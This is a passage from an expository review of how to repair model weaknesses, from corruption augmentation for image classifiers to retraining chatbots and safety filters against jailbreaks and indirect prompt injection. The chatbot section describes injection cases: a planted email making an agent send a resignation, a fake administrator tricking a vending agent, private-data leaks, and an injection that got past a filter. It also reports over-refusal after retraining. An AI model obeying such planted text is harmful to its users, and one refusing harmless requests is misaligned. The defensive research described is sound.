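In the heaviest snow, training at severity 5 was better by two or three points. In the heaviest rain, the best classifier had trained at severity 2 and reached 70.2% accuracy, compared with 62.8% for the same method trained at severity 5. Very heavy artificial rain may hide so much of the sign that the model learns little, though the researchers didn't test this. A team should tune severity on validation data.

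They also compared three ways of picking each training example: one random draw from the generator, the hardest of ten draws, and a ten-step search for a version the model gets wrong. In the heaviest snow, all three gave about 76% accuracy. In rain, with the best training severity for each method, the search reached 70.2% and random draws reached 66.1%, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.016). The search takes about ten times as much work per training batch as a random draw, so random draws are a sensible first attempt.

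Zheng, Clements and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitivity-Informed Augmentation for Robust Segmentation*, developed a way to choose severities automatically and update them during training. Their models do segmentation, which means labelling every pixel in an image, for example as road or pedestrian. The method uses 24 basic transformations, such as making the red channel lighter or rotating the image left. For each one, it calculates a curve:

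$$g(\alpha)=\frac{A(0)-A(\alpha)}{A(0)-A(1)}-\frac{K(\alpha)}{K(1)}+2\alpha$$

The strength $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1. At each strength, $A(\alpha)$ is the model's score, and $K(\alpha)$ measures how far the transformed images are from the originals, using the features of a separate network. The curve $g$ rises from 0 to 2, fastest where a small change to the image causes a large loss in the score. The method sets the five severities at the strengths where $g$ equals 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.

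Suppose that 60% of a model's total accuracy loss has occurred by $\alpha=0.4$, while the images have changed by only 20% of the maximum. Then $g = 0.6-0.2+0.8 = 1.2$, so the third severity is 0.4 instead of the 0.6 that even spacing would give. Three of the five levels are now in the range where most of this loss occurs.

Measuring the whole curve would be slow, so the method starts with a straight line between its two known ends. It then tests the model at the candidate severity where the estimate is least certain, fits a smooth curve through the results, and repeats until the candidates stop changing. Zheng and colleagues did this four times during training because the curve changes as the model improves.

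The method picks each of the 24 transformations equally often, and uses clean images for the remaining one in 25 examples. Within a transformation, the chance of picking severity $i$ is

$$p_i=\frac{A_i^2}{\sum_{j} A_j^2}$$

where $A_i$ is the model's score at that severity. This favours the levels that the model handles well. If its scores at the five levels are 70%, 60%, 50%, 30% and 10%, it trains on the easiest level 41% of the time and on the hardest less than 1% of the time. A caption in the paper describes the opposite, with worse levels sampled more often, but the formula and the explanation beside it agree. Zheng and colleagues favour easier examples because earlier work had found that segmentation models with better clean scores are also more robust.

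They tested the sensitivity analysis by training another model with the same transformations but without the analysis. The analysis raised the mIoU from 52.9% to 58.4% on street scenes altered with the 24 training transformations, and from 31.4% to 32.6% on ImageNet-C's corruptions. On photographs of real fog, rain, snow and darkness, the model trained with the analysis labelled slightly fewer pixels correctly (69.3% compared with 69.9%), though another measure improved. The analysis therefore helped mostly on the transformations used in training.

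Giving every transformation equal weight may also have been a mistake. On night images, the full method labelled 32% of pixels correctly, while AutoAugment, which uses edits learned in advance, reached 55%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that their model needed more training on dark images than equal weighting provided. A sweep would show this weakness, and the team could then raise the share of dark images in training.

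### AR2 repairs one corruption at a time

The methods so far change the training images. Zhang, Wang and Zhao (2025), in *AR2*, also change what the model learns from them. They noticed that corruption often shifts a network's attention away from the object, so they train the network to keep its attention in the same place when an image is corrupted.

They measure attention with a class activation map, which shows how much each region of an image contributes to the score for a class $c$:

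$$M_c(x)=\sum_k w_k^c\,f_k(x)$$

Each $f_k$ is a map of where the network's last convolutional layer detects feature $k$, and $w_k^c$ is the weight of that feature for the class. A frozen copy of the original network supplies a reference map for each clean image. AR2 then trains the network to reduce

$$\sum_{c}\Big[\mathrm{MSE}\big(M_c(x),M_c^{\text{ref}}(x)\big)+\alpha\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(M_c(x'),M_c^{\text{ref}}(x)\big)\Big]$$

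where $x'$ is the corrupted version of $x$, $\mathrm{MSE}$ is the mean squared difference between two maps, and the sum covers the classes that the network considers most likely for either image. The first term keeps attention on clean images where it was. The second moves attention on corrupted images towards the same place. This stage doesn't train the network to give correct labels, so AR2 alternates it with ordinary fine-tuning on clean and corrupted images.

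Zhang and colleagues trained a separate model for each of the 15 corruptions, always at severity 3, and tested each at all five severities. On CIFAR-10-C, the mean corruption error (mCE) fell from 94.2 to 30.4, compared with 42.5 for AugMix. Fine-tuning without the attention stage reduced it only to 82.0.

This ablation may exaggerate the importance of attention. Under Gaussian noise, fine-tuning alone lowered the corruption error only from 186 to 166, whereas AR2 lowered it to 37. But with fine-tuning alone, Vasiljevic and colleagues recovered most of the accuracy lost to blur, and Rusak and colleagues more than doubled accuracy under noise. A better-tuned baseline might have closed much of the gap.

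The comparison with AugMix is also uneven, because AR2's score combines 15 specialist models, each tested on the corruption it was trained on, while AugMix produces one model that has to handle all the corruptions. A car would have to recognise the type of corruption and switch models to get the same benefit on the road. Zhang and colleagues list a single model for all corruptions as future work.

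### Reading a transfer matrix

Each AR2 model was trained on one corruption, so Zhang and colleagues could measure how that training affected performance on all the others. They arranged the results in a transfer matrix, with a column for each repaired model and a row for each test corruption. The diagonal shows how much each repair helped with its own target, and the other 210 cells show side effects on the other corruptions.

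On CIFAR-10-C, corruption error rose in only 7 of those 210 cells, by 6.8 points at most. Six of the seven came from the model repaired for contrast and the other from the model repaired for fog. On ImageNet-C, it rose in 72 of 210 cells, by 0.84 points on average. Some of these 72 increases may reflect a small general loss of accuracy, because the repaired ImageNet models also had higher error on clean images, averaging 24.3% compared with 23.9% for the original.

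A team can use a matrix like this to decide what to train on. The invented example below shows how the error rate of the carmaker's model changes, in percentage points, after each of three repairs.

| Tested on | Trained on fog | Trained on low contrast | Trained on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | −20 | −13 | +4 |
| Low contrast | −12 | −17 | +3 |
| Noise | +1 | +2 | −25 |
| Clean images | +1 | +1 | 0 |

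If the team has room for two corruptions, fog and noise look like the best pair, because fog training already gives most of the benefit of contrast training. But each column describes a model trained on one corruption, and the gains may not add up when a model trains on both. The mixtures that Geirhos and colleagues tried give reason to doubt that they will, so the team has to train on the pair and repeat the sweep to check.

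The overlap score that Laugros and colleagues developed comes from the same kind of experiment, but it is less useful for choosing repairs. It averages the effects in both directions, so it hides cases where training on fog helps with contrast more than training on contrast helps with fog. It also replaces negative values with zero, which hides cases where training on one corruption makes the model worse on another.

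### Corruptions that get worse

Retraining on one corruption can make a model worse on others. In the best-known example, Yin and colleagues found that training on noise can lower accuracy on foggy and low-contrast images. A rise in average accuracy can hide this loss, because ImageNet-C has three noise corruptions and only one each of fog and contrast.

Training against pixel attacks hurts accuracy more. Rusak and colleagues found that it lowered ResNet-50's average accuracy on ImageNet-C by ten points, with particularly large drops on fog and low contrast. Accuracy on clean images fell from 76.1% to 60.5%.

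Corruption training usually reduces clean accuracy much less. The tuned Gaussian noise lowered it by only 0.2 points. REVa raised the Swin V2 model's clean error from 7.2% to 8.5%, a small absolute increase but about 18% more mistakes on ordinary images. These methods all keep clean images in the training mix, which probably limits the loss.

### Classes that get worse

A model can also improve on average while some classes get worse. In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) found that a ResNet-50's accuracy on barn spiders fell from 68% to 46% when they added random cropping, a standard augmentation, to its ImageNet training.

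An augmentation may preserve the correct label for some classes but not others. A crop of a zebra still shows stripes, but a crop of a spider may leave out the markings that identify the species. Similarly, fog would rarely make a stop sign look like a speed limit sign, but it could hide the difference between a 30 and an 80.

Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) found in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* that most of the affected classes were ambiguous, often appeared together in the same photograph, or differed only in fine detail. With labels that allow several correct answers per image, many of the reported drops turned out to be labelling problems. Other drops were real, and using different augmentation for different classes reduced the harm.

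Both studies examined ordinary augmentation, so they don't show how often retraining on corruptions harms a class, but they are good reason to compare every class before and after retraining. The comparison also has to allow for chance. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so a fall from 68% to 46% is a net loss of 11 images. Even if no image improved, McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.001. That would be convincing for a class chosen in advance, but not for the worst of 1,000 classes, because Holm's correction requires the smallest p-value to be no more than 0.00005. The team should test the class again on new images before changing its augmentation.

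### Choosing between targeted and broad augmentation

Targeted training has the clearest advantage when the team knows which corruption the model will face and can imitate it well. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues trained classifiers on generated snow, and these reached about 76% accuracy in the heaviest snow, compared with about 55% for classifiers trained with AugMix. However, they left out AugMix's consistency loss, so the experiment did not test the full method.

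Results for AugMix vary widely between papers. Zhang and colleagues report an mCE of 64.1 on ImageNet-C, while *Suppress and Diversify* reports 72.8. This difference of nearly nine points is almost as large as AR2's lead over AugMix on that benchmark. A targeted method's lead over AugMix therefore means little unless the researchers trained both with equal care.

Broad training has also improved since AugMix. *Suppress and Diversify* reports the mean corruption error (mCE, lower is better) of several recipes on ImageNet-C and on two suites with other corruptions, ImageNet-$\bar{C}$ and ImageNet-3DCC.

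| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C mCE | ImageNet-$\bar{C}$ mCE | ImageNet-3DCC mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 75.7 | 76.7 | 79.4 | 73.2 |
| AugMix | 76.2 | 72.8 | 74.8 | 70.3 |
| TrivialAugment | 76.7 | 70.3 | 75.5 | 67.5 |
| Mixup | 76.7 | 71.7 | 71.4 | 70.1 |
| ResNet-50 with a modern recipe | 80.7 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 62.3 |

TrivialAugment applies one random edit to each image, and Mixup blends pairs of images and their labels. The modern recipe combines stronger augmentation with better training settings. It lowered mCE by at least ten points on all three suites and raised clean accuracy by five points, without anyone diagnosing the model's weak spots. Users benefit from the whole gain on corrupted images, though part of it reflects the better clean accuracy.

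It makes sense to train with a strong broad recipe first and run the sweep on the resulting model, because the recipe may already have removed some weak spots. The team can then add the corruptions that the model still handles poorly and that are likely to occur in use. To learn whether the diagnosis was worth the effort, the team should train three versions for the same length of time: one with the broad recipe alone, one with the diagnosed corruptions added, and one with the same number of randomly chosen corruptions added.

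## Repairing language models and their safety filters after attacks

A team usually has to retrain an image classifier to fix a weak spot. Chatbot developers have more choices because a chatbot is one part of a larger system. Many services run a *filter*, a separate model that checks requests, replies or both and blocks those that look harmful. After a successful attack, the developers can retrain the chatbot, retrain the filter, or change the software around them.

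### Choosing what to repair

The choice matters especially for AI agents, which read emails and web pages and act on a user's behalf. An attacker can plant instructions in that material, such as an order to forward private messages. Researchers call this an *indirect prompt injection*.

Retraining the model suits weaknesses that depend on context. "Send me the report" is an ordinary instruction when the user writes it, but may be an attack when it appears in a stranger's email. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents follow planted instructions because they don't reliably separate instructions from data, and that an outside filter doesn't fix this. But retraining can cause over-refusal, as it did when Andriushchenko and Flammarion taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse past-tense attacks.

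Retraining a filter is a good response to attacks with a recognisable form, and the team can do it without changing the chatbot. Filters are less useful against attacks that look like ordinary correspondence. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes injections that resemble the tricks fraudsters use on office staff, and reports that filters usually miss them. Detecting such a message is as hard as detecting a lie, and the filter often lacks the context needed to check it.

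Changing the surrounding system makes the most sense when a single successful attack could do serious damage. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The worker's employer expects that someone will eventually fool the worker, so it caps the refunds. ChatGPT has a similar safeguard called Safe Url, which detects when the assistant is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, then asks the user to confirm or blocks the transfer. OpenAI gives no figures for how often Safe Url works.

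Developers can also change the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company puts its rules on when an agent must ask for confirmation in these instructions partly so that it can update them quickly. Earlier models also needed warnings in the instructions to stop them overwriting users' files, but GPT-5.6 learned to avoid this in training. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, matched GPT-5.5 at completing tasks without overwriting data.

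One round of testing can lead to several kinds of repair. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product's engineering, some by fixing how it enforced its policies, and others by training its filters further.

### Training a filter from one example of each attack

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) ran an early controlled test of filter retraining. The team, which included researchers from Anthropic, asked how well a developer could block a whole type of jailbreak after seeing one successful example. They tested six types, such as encoding a request or steering a conversation gradually towards a forbidden topic. The filter was Llama Guard 2, a small language model that classifies requests as safe or unsafe. It protected the chatbots GPT-4o,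 Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

The repair had four steps:

1. Take one successful example of each attack type.
2. Have another language model write 1,000 variants for each type, keeping the strategy but changing the harmful request. Some variants were poor imitations, but the researchers used them anyway.
3. Fine-tune the filter on the attacks and an equal number of harmless requests. There were about 5,000 to 6,000 of each, depending on the chatbot.
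4. Set the filter's threshold so that it refuses no more often than before.

The last step prevents a false repair. A filter gives each request $x$ a score $s(x)$ and blocks it if the score exceeds a threshold $t$. Fine-tuning could raise the scores of all requests, which would stop more attacks simply by blocking more of everything. To prevent this, a team can choose $t$ so that

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[s(x_i)>t\big]=r_0$$

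where $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are harmless requests and $r_0$ is the share of them that the old filter blocked. If the old filter blocked 20 of 1,000, the new threshold should also block 20.

Peng and colleagues then tested the filter on new harmful requests. The attack success rate fell by 99.6% of its original value on the six attack types used in training. It fell by 93.6% on variants of those types that the researchers had kept out of training, such as an encoding attack that used a different code.

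Most of the benefit came from the generated variants. When the researchers trained the filter on repeated copies of the original examples, attacks succeeded 12% of the time, averaged over familiar and unseen variants. With 1,000 variants per type, the average fell to 1.3%. Attack success was about 40% lower when the strongest model wrote the variants than when the weakest did, although the improvement wasn't steady from one model to the next.

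### Why pattern-matching rules generalized worse

The same experiment tested a filter that takes less compute to run. A language model wrote regular expressions (text-matching rules) for the observed attacks and their variants. It revised each rule, up to five times, until the rule matched the attack but none of a set of harmless requests. The system then blocked any request that matched a rule.

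After one example of each type, these rules cut the success of familiar attacks more than 15-fold, but they lost much more of their effect on unseen variants than the fine-tuned filter did. This is likely because a rule matches particular characters or phrases, so a rule for one code misses an attack that uses the same strategy with another code. Llama Guard 2 could already recognise many harmful requests before fine-tuning, so it probably relied less on exact wording, though Peng and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

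Rules can still be a useful stopgap while a team trains a better filter. The researchers also tried adding a short safety reminder to each request. The reminder worked better than the rules or the fine-tuned filter when no generated variants were used, but adding variants barely improved it.

The filter, Llama Guard 2, is itself a language model, so it can follow instructions in the text it is supposed to judge. The researchers used this weakness to get one of their six attacks past it. A team that adds a filter should therefore attack both the filter and the model when testing.

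Rapid response also depends on the developer noticing the first attacks soon enough to repair the filter before more succeed. Peng and colleagues assumed that the developer could identify harmful replies after sending them, but not quickly enough to stop them. They consider the approach more suitable when each failure does little harm or when an attacker needs many successful exchanges to do serious harm. Repairing the filter afterwards is too late if a single answer could cause a disaster.

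### Training Gemini on planted instructions

Google DeepMind retrained Gemini itself. Shi and colleagues first built an automated system that searched for planted text that would make Gemini 2.0 leak private information, such as a passport number from earlier in the conversation. When the model had no defences, at least one of their three search methods succeeded on more than 70% of test conversations in every scenario.

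The researchers used the system to build training data for Gemini 2.5. They wrote varied conversations in which the model used tools such as email, then inserted attacks that had worked. To get a correct response to each, they ran the model again with a warning about private information at the end of the prompt. They kept responses in which the attack failed, and a second model checked that each response carried out the user's request and ignored the planted one. Training on the model's own responses was less likely to disturb its ordinary behaviour. The researchers combined this fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour instead of supplying a correct response to copy.

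The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool. The table shows attack success after the researchers reran all three searches on the new model.

| Tool | Search method | Gemini 2.0 (%) | Gemini 2.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Tree search (TAP) | 99.8 | 53.6 |
| Email | Actor–critic | 66.2 | 40.8 |
| Email | Beam search | 74.8 | 4.2 |
| Calendar | Tree search (TAP) | 100 | 94.6 |
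| Calendar | Actor–critic | 96.8 | 59.6 |
| Calendar | Beam search | 98.6 | 0 |

Shi and colleagues report an average reduction of about 47%, which matches the average drop in percentage points. The drop is almost the same for the two tools, but the training did not carry over fully to the calendar. Much of the calendar's average drop comes from beam search, which produces random-looking text and stopped working altogether. The best method, which an attacker would choose, still succeeded against the calendar 94.6% of the time.

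The result was much better on an easier test, which replayed 1,799 prompts containing attacks designed for Gemini 2.0 and used five tools absent from the training data. The attack success rate fell from 92% to 18%. The researchers warn that this test alone would have made Gemini 2.5 look more robust than it was, because real attackers adapt to the new model.

Adding the warning to Gemini 2.5's prompt lowered tree search's success rate on the calendar from 94.6% to 6.2%. Most of this low rate is due to the warning, since the same method succeeded only 10.8% of the time on Gemini 2.0 with the warning. However, the warning told the model not to reveal private information, which was the same harm the test measured. Users sometimes want an agent to share such information with someone they trust. Shi and colleagues also expect the warning may work less well against more complicated attacks.

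The researchers found no noticeable loss of general ability in Gemini 2.5 after the attack training. Their evidence includes a score of 1392, level with other leading models, on LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. They don't give a score for the same model without the attack training, so the leaderboard result can't rule out a small loss. Without that comparison, it is also hard to say how much of the change from Gemini 2.0 to 2.5 came from this training.

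### OpenAI's automated attackers

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar repair to a browser agent already in use. OpenAI trained a language model to attack the agent, using a simulator to show how the agent would respond to each attempt. The attacker found a class of injections that human testers had not reported. In one demonstration, a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation instead of writing an out-of-office reply.

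OpenAI trained the agent against the new attacks, concentrating on those that still worked, and released the updated model to all Atlas users. It also strengthened the safeguards around the model. However, it didn't publish the attacks' success rates from before and after the update, so outsiders can't tell how well the repair worked.

The company published much more about the next version of this process. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker trained with about as much computation as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning of a recent flagship model. The attacker trained alongside many defending models with different weaknesses, because it often settled on a narrow set of tricks when it faced only one. It earned a reward when an injection worked, and a defender earned one when it resisted and still completed the user's task.

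A smaller controlled experiment compared this method with training against attackers that didn't learn. Training against the learning attacker produced the most robust defender, and did so fastest. This is better evidence for the method than a comparison between successive commercial models, which differ in many other ways.

OpenAI then included GPT-Red's attacks in GPT-5.6's training. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held out one data set from each area, such as web search, and all the data sets for agents that write software. GPT-5.6 resisted from just over 50% to 89% of attacks, depending on the test. Ambiguous tasks or faulty grading caused some errors in these tests, but the lower scores suggest that many strong attacks still worked.

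GPT-5.6 did much better on other tests. It resisted every attack in a data set that people wrote for a 2025 competition, after the researchers corrected one mistake in the grading. Its resistance to direct attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning was 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. An early version of GPT-Red had discovered this type of attack, so the gain shows that OpenAI repaired a known weakness, but not how well the model would resist an unfamiliar type of attack.

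OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), a shorter account of the project, reports that GPT-Red's direct injections against the finished model succeeded 0.05% of the time. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the success rates for indirect injections as 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.32% and 2.94% for the two smaller models, Terra and Luna. These are rates per attempt. GPT-Red had learned by attacking models up to GPT-5.5, and further training against GPT-5.6 might make it more successful.

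The improvement didn't extend to jailbreaks spread over several turns, where GPT-5.6 Sol performed about as well as GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's tests. Wallace and colleagues note that GPT-Red had received less training on jailbreaks and on conversations with several turns.

GPT-Red also posed as a trusted administrator and tricked a vending-machine agent in OpenAI's office into changing a price to $0.50. More training might make the agent harder to trick, but software that checks the sender's identity would address the problem more directly. OpenAI says new safeguards are being tested.

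Evidence from outside the laboratories is more limited. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, describes an email agent that did not reveal its secret in 6,000 attempts to extract it. The agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and its instructions included explicit rules against obeying emails, so training may not fully explain the result. Willison thinks training has made prompt injections much harder, but he still advises against using agents where an injection could do irreversible damage.

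### Checking that harmless requests still work

A model that refuses everything would pass every one of these attack tests. Teams therefore need to test harmless requests before and after each repair, and different tests detect different losses:

- *Ordinary requests.* WildChat is a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. A rise in refusals here means that a repair would affect many users.
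- *Borderline requests.* XSTest contains 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as questions about a fictional character's credit card. OR-Bench tests the same problem.
- *Answer quality.* AlpacaEval has a language model compare answers with those of a reference model. It can detect vague or evasive answers as well as refusals.

When Peng and colleagues tested their fine-tuned filter on WildChat, refusals rose only slightly. This result may be too favourable, because the filter's harmless training examples also came from WildChat, and the researchers acknowledge that fine-tuning probably adapted the filter to it. WildChat had also been screened for inappropriate content, so it was a weak test of how the filter handles borderline requests.

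A stricter test would use harmless requests in the same form as the attacks, such as an encoded recipe or a role-play about gardening. If role-play appears only in the attacks used to train a filter, the filter may learn to block all role-play. Xue and colleagues studied models that similarly learned to refuse harmless phrases.

OpenAI's training method partly addresses this problem, because a defending model doesn't earn the full reward if it ignores an injection but abandons the user's task. The company reports that GPT-5.6's ordinary capabilities were unaffected and says it also tested for over-refusal, but doesn't publish the scores.

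OpenAI is more open about the drawbacks of its filters. GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, and OpenAI acknowledges that they can get in the way of harmless users. Those users can retry a blocked request on a less capable model. This preserves more protection than loosening the filter for everyone, but it doesn't help someone whose legitimate work needs the stronger model.

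### Combining defences

If one filter misses an attack, another may catch it. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) tested how much combining filters helps. They started with 19 attacks and 15 defences and chose five attacks to represent the rest. The defences filtered requests, modified requests before the model received them, or filtered replies. None involved retraining the chatbot.

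They recommend three combinations for different priorities. The table shows the average relative fall in attack success on two older models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5, and the average relative change in AlpacaEval score on three others. The delay is the extra time per answer on Llama 3 8B.

| Priority | Defences | Fall in attack success (%) | Change in answer quality (%) | Extra delay (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
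| Security | Two request filters, one request modification, three reply filters | 97.4 | −9.2 | 2.16 |
| Answer quality | Two request filters, two reply filters | 94.6 | −7.8 | 0.48 |
| Low memory use | Two request filters | 86.7 | −9.6 | −0.02 |

Adding filters brings diminishing returns. In the low-memory combination, one filter alone cut attack success by 79.9% and the other by 54.0%. With both running, 13% of the original success rate remained, compared with about 9% if they had missed attacks independently ($0.201 \times 0.46$). This comparison is rough because the figures are averages over different attacks, but it suggests that the filters tend to miss the same attacks. A team choosing a second filter should look for one that catches what the first misses, even if its overall score is lower.

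Modifying the request alone cut attack success by only 30.5% at best. The warning in the Gemini experiment was far more effective, perhaps because it named the one harm the attackers were trying to cause. Attackers can use jailbreaks to request many kinds of harmful content, so a single reminder has to cover much more.

Luo and Han then tested the three combinations on two newer models, using 200 harmful requests, most of which weren't in the original set. They also measured false refusals on XSTest, where neither model had refused anything without the defences.

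| Model | Priority | Fall in attack success (%) | Change in answer quality (%) | False refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | Security | 100.0 | +1.4 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Answer quality | 92.3 | −1.9 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Low memory use | 90.4 | −6.3 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Security | 96.3 | −0.5 | 8.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Answer quality | 96.1 | −2.5 | 7.2 |
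| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Low memory use | 84.8 | −10.1 | 1.2 |

The two measures of harm to ordinary users rank the combinations differently. The low-memory combination refused only 3 of the 250 XSTest prompts but caused the largest loss of answer quality. The security combination refused 19 or 20 of them and hardly changed answer quality. A team that ran only one of these tests could choose the wrong combination for its users. A children's homework service might accept more false refusals than a service for security researchers, which would receive borderline requests all day.

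The study covers only attacks that use a single message, and Luo and Han chose the five attacks by how well they worked on undefended models. An attack designed to get past a particular filter might succeed more often. They also left out the most advanced commercial models because the attacks almost never succeeded on them in early trials. On those models, the extra filters would block few additional attacks in this test but could still refuse harmless requests, so a developer should measure how often attacks still succeed before adding them.

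## When training data resembles the test's transformations

A repair can raise a model's test score without making the model more robust in general. This happens when a team trains on the test's own transformations, on similar ones, or against a fixed list of attacks that the test repeats. The higher score may be accurate for those transformations, but it is weak evidence of robustness to others.

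### ImageNet-C's training rule

Hendrycks and Dietterich allow researchers who use ImageNet-C to train on ImageNet and other data of their choice, but say they should avoid the benchmark's 15 corruptions. Anyone who does train on them should state it clearly. The benchmark is meant to measure how well a model copes with new corruptions, as people easily do when they see a photograph with an unfamiliar Instagram filter. If a model has trained on the test's corruptions, its score no longer measures that ability, and researchers will overestimate its robustness.

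Because the rule excludes corruptions by name, it still allows other distortions, such as uniform noise, and ordinary augmentation, such as cropping and mirroring. Uniform noise looks much like the Gaussian noise in the test, so a team can follow the rule and still train on near copies of the test's corruptions.

### Improving on motion blur without training on it

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, used a small experiment on CIFAR-10 to show the effect of training on near copies of the test's transformations. They trained several models, each with one kind of simple image edit, and tested them all on images with motion blur. They made each training image by overlaying randomly edited copies of the original, much as AugMix does.

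The models trained on shifted, sheared or rotated copies made far fewer errors on motion-blurred images than a model trained on clean images, even though none of the training edits was motion blur. The models trained on colour edits did no better than the model trained on clean images. The geometric edits probably helped because several slightly shifted copies of a photograph, laid on top of each other, look like a blurred photograph.

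The improvement on motion blur is real and would benefit a team whose cameras shake, but it is not evidence of how the model performs on corruptions that look nothing like overlaid copies.

### Measuring how close the training data is to the test

To study this more widely, Mintun and colleagues needed a number for how much a training edit resembles a test corruption. They take a network trained with only default augmentation and record the output of its last hidden layer, $\hat f(x)$, for an image $x$. They then describe a transformation $t$ by the average change it makes to that output:

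$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big]$$

Two transformations with similar values of $f$ have similar effects on the network, even if their code is completely different. The *minimal sample distance* between an augmentation scheme $p_a$ and a corruption $p_c$ is

$$d_{\text{MSD}}(p_a,p_c)=\min_{a\in A}\big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_c}[f(c)]\big\|$$

where $A$ is a large random sample of edits from the scheme. It is the distance from the average version of the corruption to the single closest training edit.

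Suppose the network has only two features and the corruption's average is at (4, 0). If a scheme produces edits at (0, 0), (0, 3) and (4, 1), the closest edit is 1 away, so the minimal sample distance is 1. The average of the three edits is about 3 away, so using that distance instead would make the scheme look much less like the corruption.

Mintun and colleagues use the closest edit because a network can learn from rare examples. They trained models on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur in different proportions, then tested them on impulse noise. The error stayed low until the mixture contained almost no impulse noise. So an overlap with the test can matter even if it affects only a small share of the training images.

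They then trained a model on each of the 512 possible subsets of nine common edits, five geometric and four involving colour. For each corruption in CIFAR-10-C, they compared the models' errors with the minimal sample distances. Error tended to be lower when the training edits were closer to the corruption. The rank correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions, including 0.90 for impulse noise and 0.86 for motion blur.

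The exceptions were pixelation (0.35), JPEG compression (0.33) and brightness (0.27). Mintun and colleagues suggest that the network's features may represent the brightness corruption poorly because brightness varies so much between images. A small distance is therefore a good reason to suspect a near copy, though a near copy can also have a large distance.

A correlation across subsets doesn't prove that resemblance causes the improvement, since subsets with more edits might be better for other reasons. Mintun and colleagues tested this more directly. They drew 100,000 edits from AugMix, sorted them by their distance from the test corruptions, and trained models on small selections:

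- About 1,000 edits chosen at random worked as well as the full AugMix scheme, which normally produces about 5 million different edits during training.
- About 100 of the closest edits were enough to beat full AugMix, though choosing close edits improved accuracy by only about one point.
- Using the farthest edits lowered accuracy by about five points.

All of these edits came from the same scheme, so their resemblance to the test probably explains much of the difference. Using only close edits brought a small benefit, so a team can add many unrelated edits to its training data and lose little on the corruptions it already handles.

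The measure also detects resemblances that people might miss. Patch Gaussian, an augmentation that adds noise to square patches of an image, is close to glass blur because glass blur shuffles nearby pixels and so acts more like noise than blur. This may help explain why Nuhu and colleagues found that a model trained with glass blur got worse on motion blur and defocus blur.

### A second benchmark of unfamiliar corruptions

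If augmentation helps partly because it resembles the test corruptions, it should help less on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-$\bar C$ to check this. *Suppress and Diversify* later used it as one of several extra suites for comparing broad training recipes.

They adapted 30 new corruptions from image filters and noise patterns available online and made ten severities of each. They then generated 100,000 candidate benchmarks of ten corruptions and measured how far each candidate's corruptions were from the nearest ones in ImageNet-C. They kept the ten corruptions that contributed most to this distance. These include a checkerboard of blocked-out squares, bright sparkles, wave patterns, and distortion like that seen through rippling water.

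Stronger corruptions tend to be farther from everything else, so selecting for distance alone would have produced a harder test. To prevent this, Mintun and colleagues considered only candidates on which a model with default augmentation had nearly the same error as on ImageNet-C. They also fixed the selection method before looking at results for any other augmentation, so they didn't choose corruptions to make particular methods fail.

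The table shows the results for ResNet-50. The last column is each method's improvement over default augmentation on the new suite divided by its improvement on ImageNet-C.

| Training | ImageNet-C error (%) | ImageNet-$\bar C$ error (%) | Share of improvement kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default augmentation | 58.1 | 57.7 | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 65 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 60 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 58 |
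| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 55 |
| Learned noise | 48.8 | 53.9 | 41 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | 33 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 13 |

DeepAugment distorts images by passing them through a deliberately damaged image-processing network, and Stylized-ImageNet renders them in the style of artworks. Rusak and colleagues developed the learned noise method.

On ImageNet-C, AugMix and Patch Gaussian are practically tied. On the new suite, AugMix is ahead by 4.2 points, and Patch Gaussian is only 1.1 points better than default augmentation. A team that looked only at ImageNet-C would have no reason to prefer AugMix.

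Patch Gaussian can also make models less accurate on images outside the original test. On the CIFAR-10 version of the new suite, it raised the error from 42.9% to 59.5% on pictures with coloured fringes, a fault that real lenses produce.

### Whether the new benchmark is simply harder

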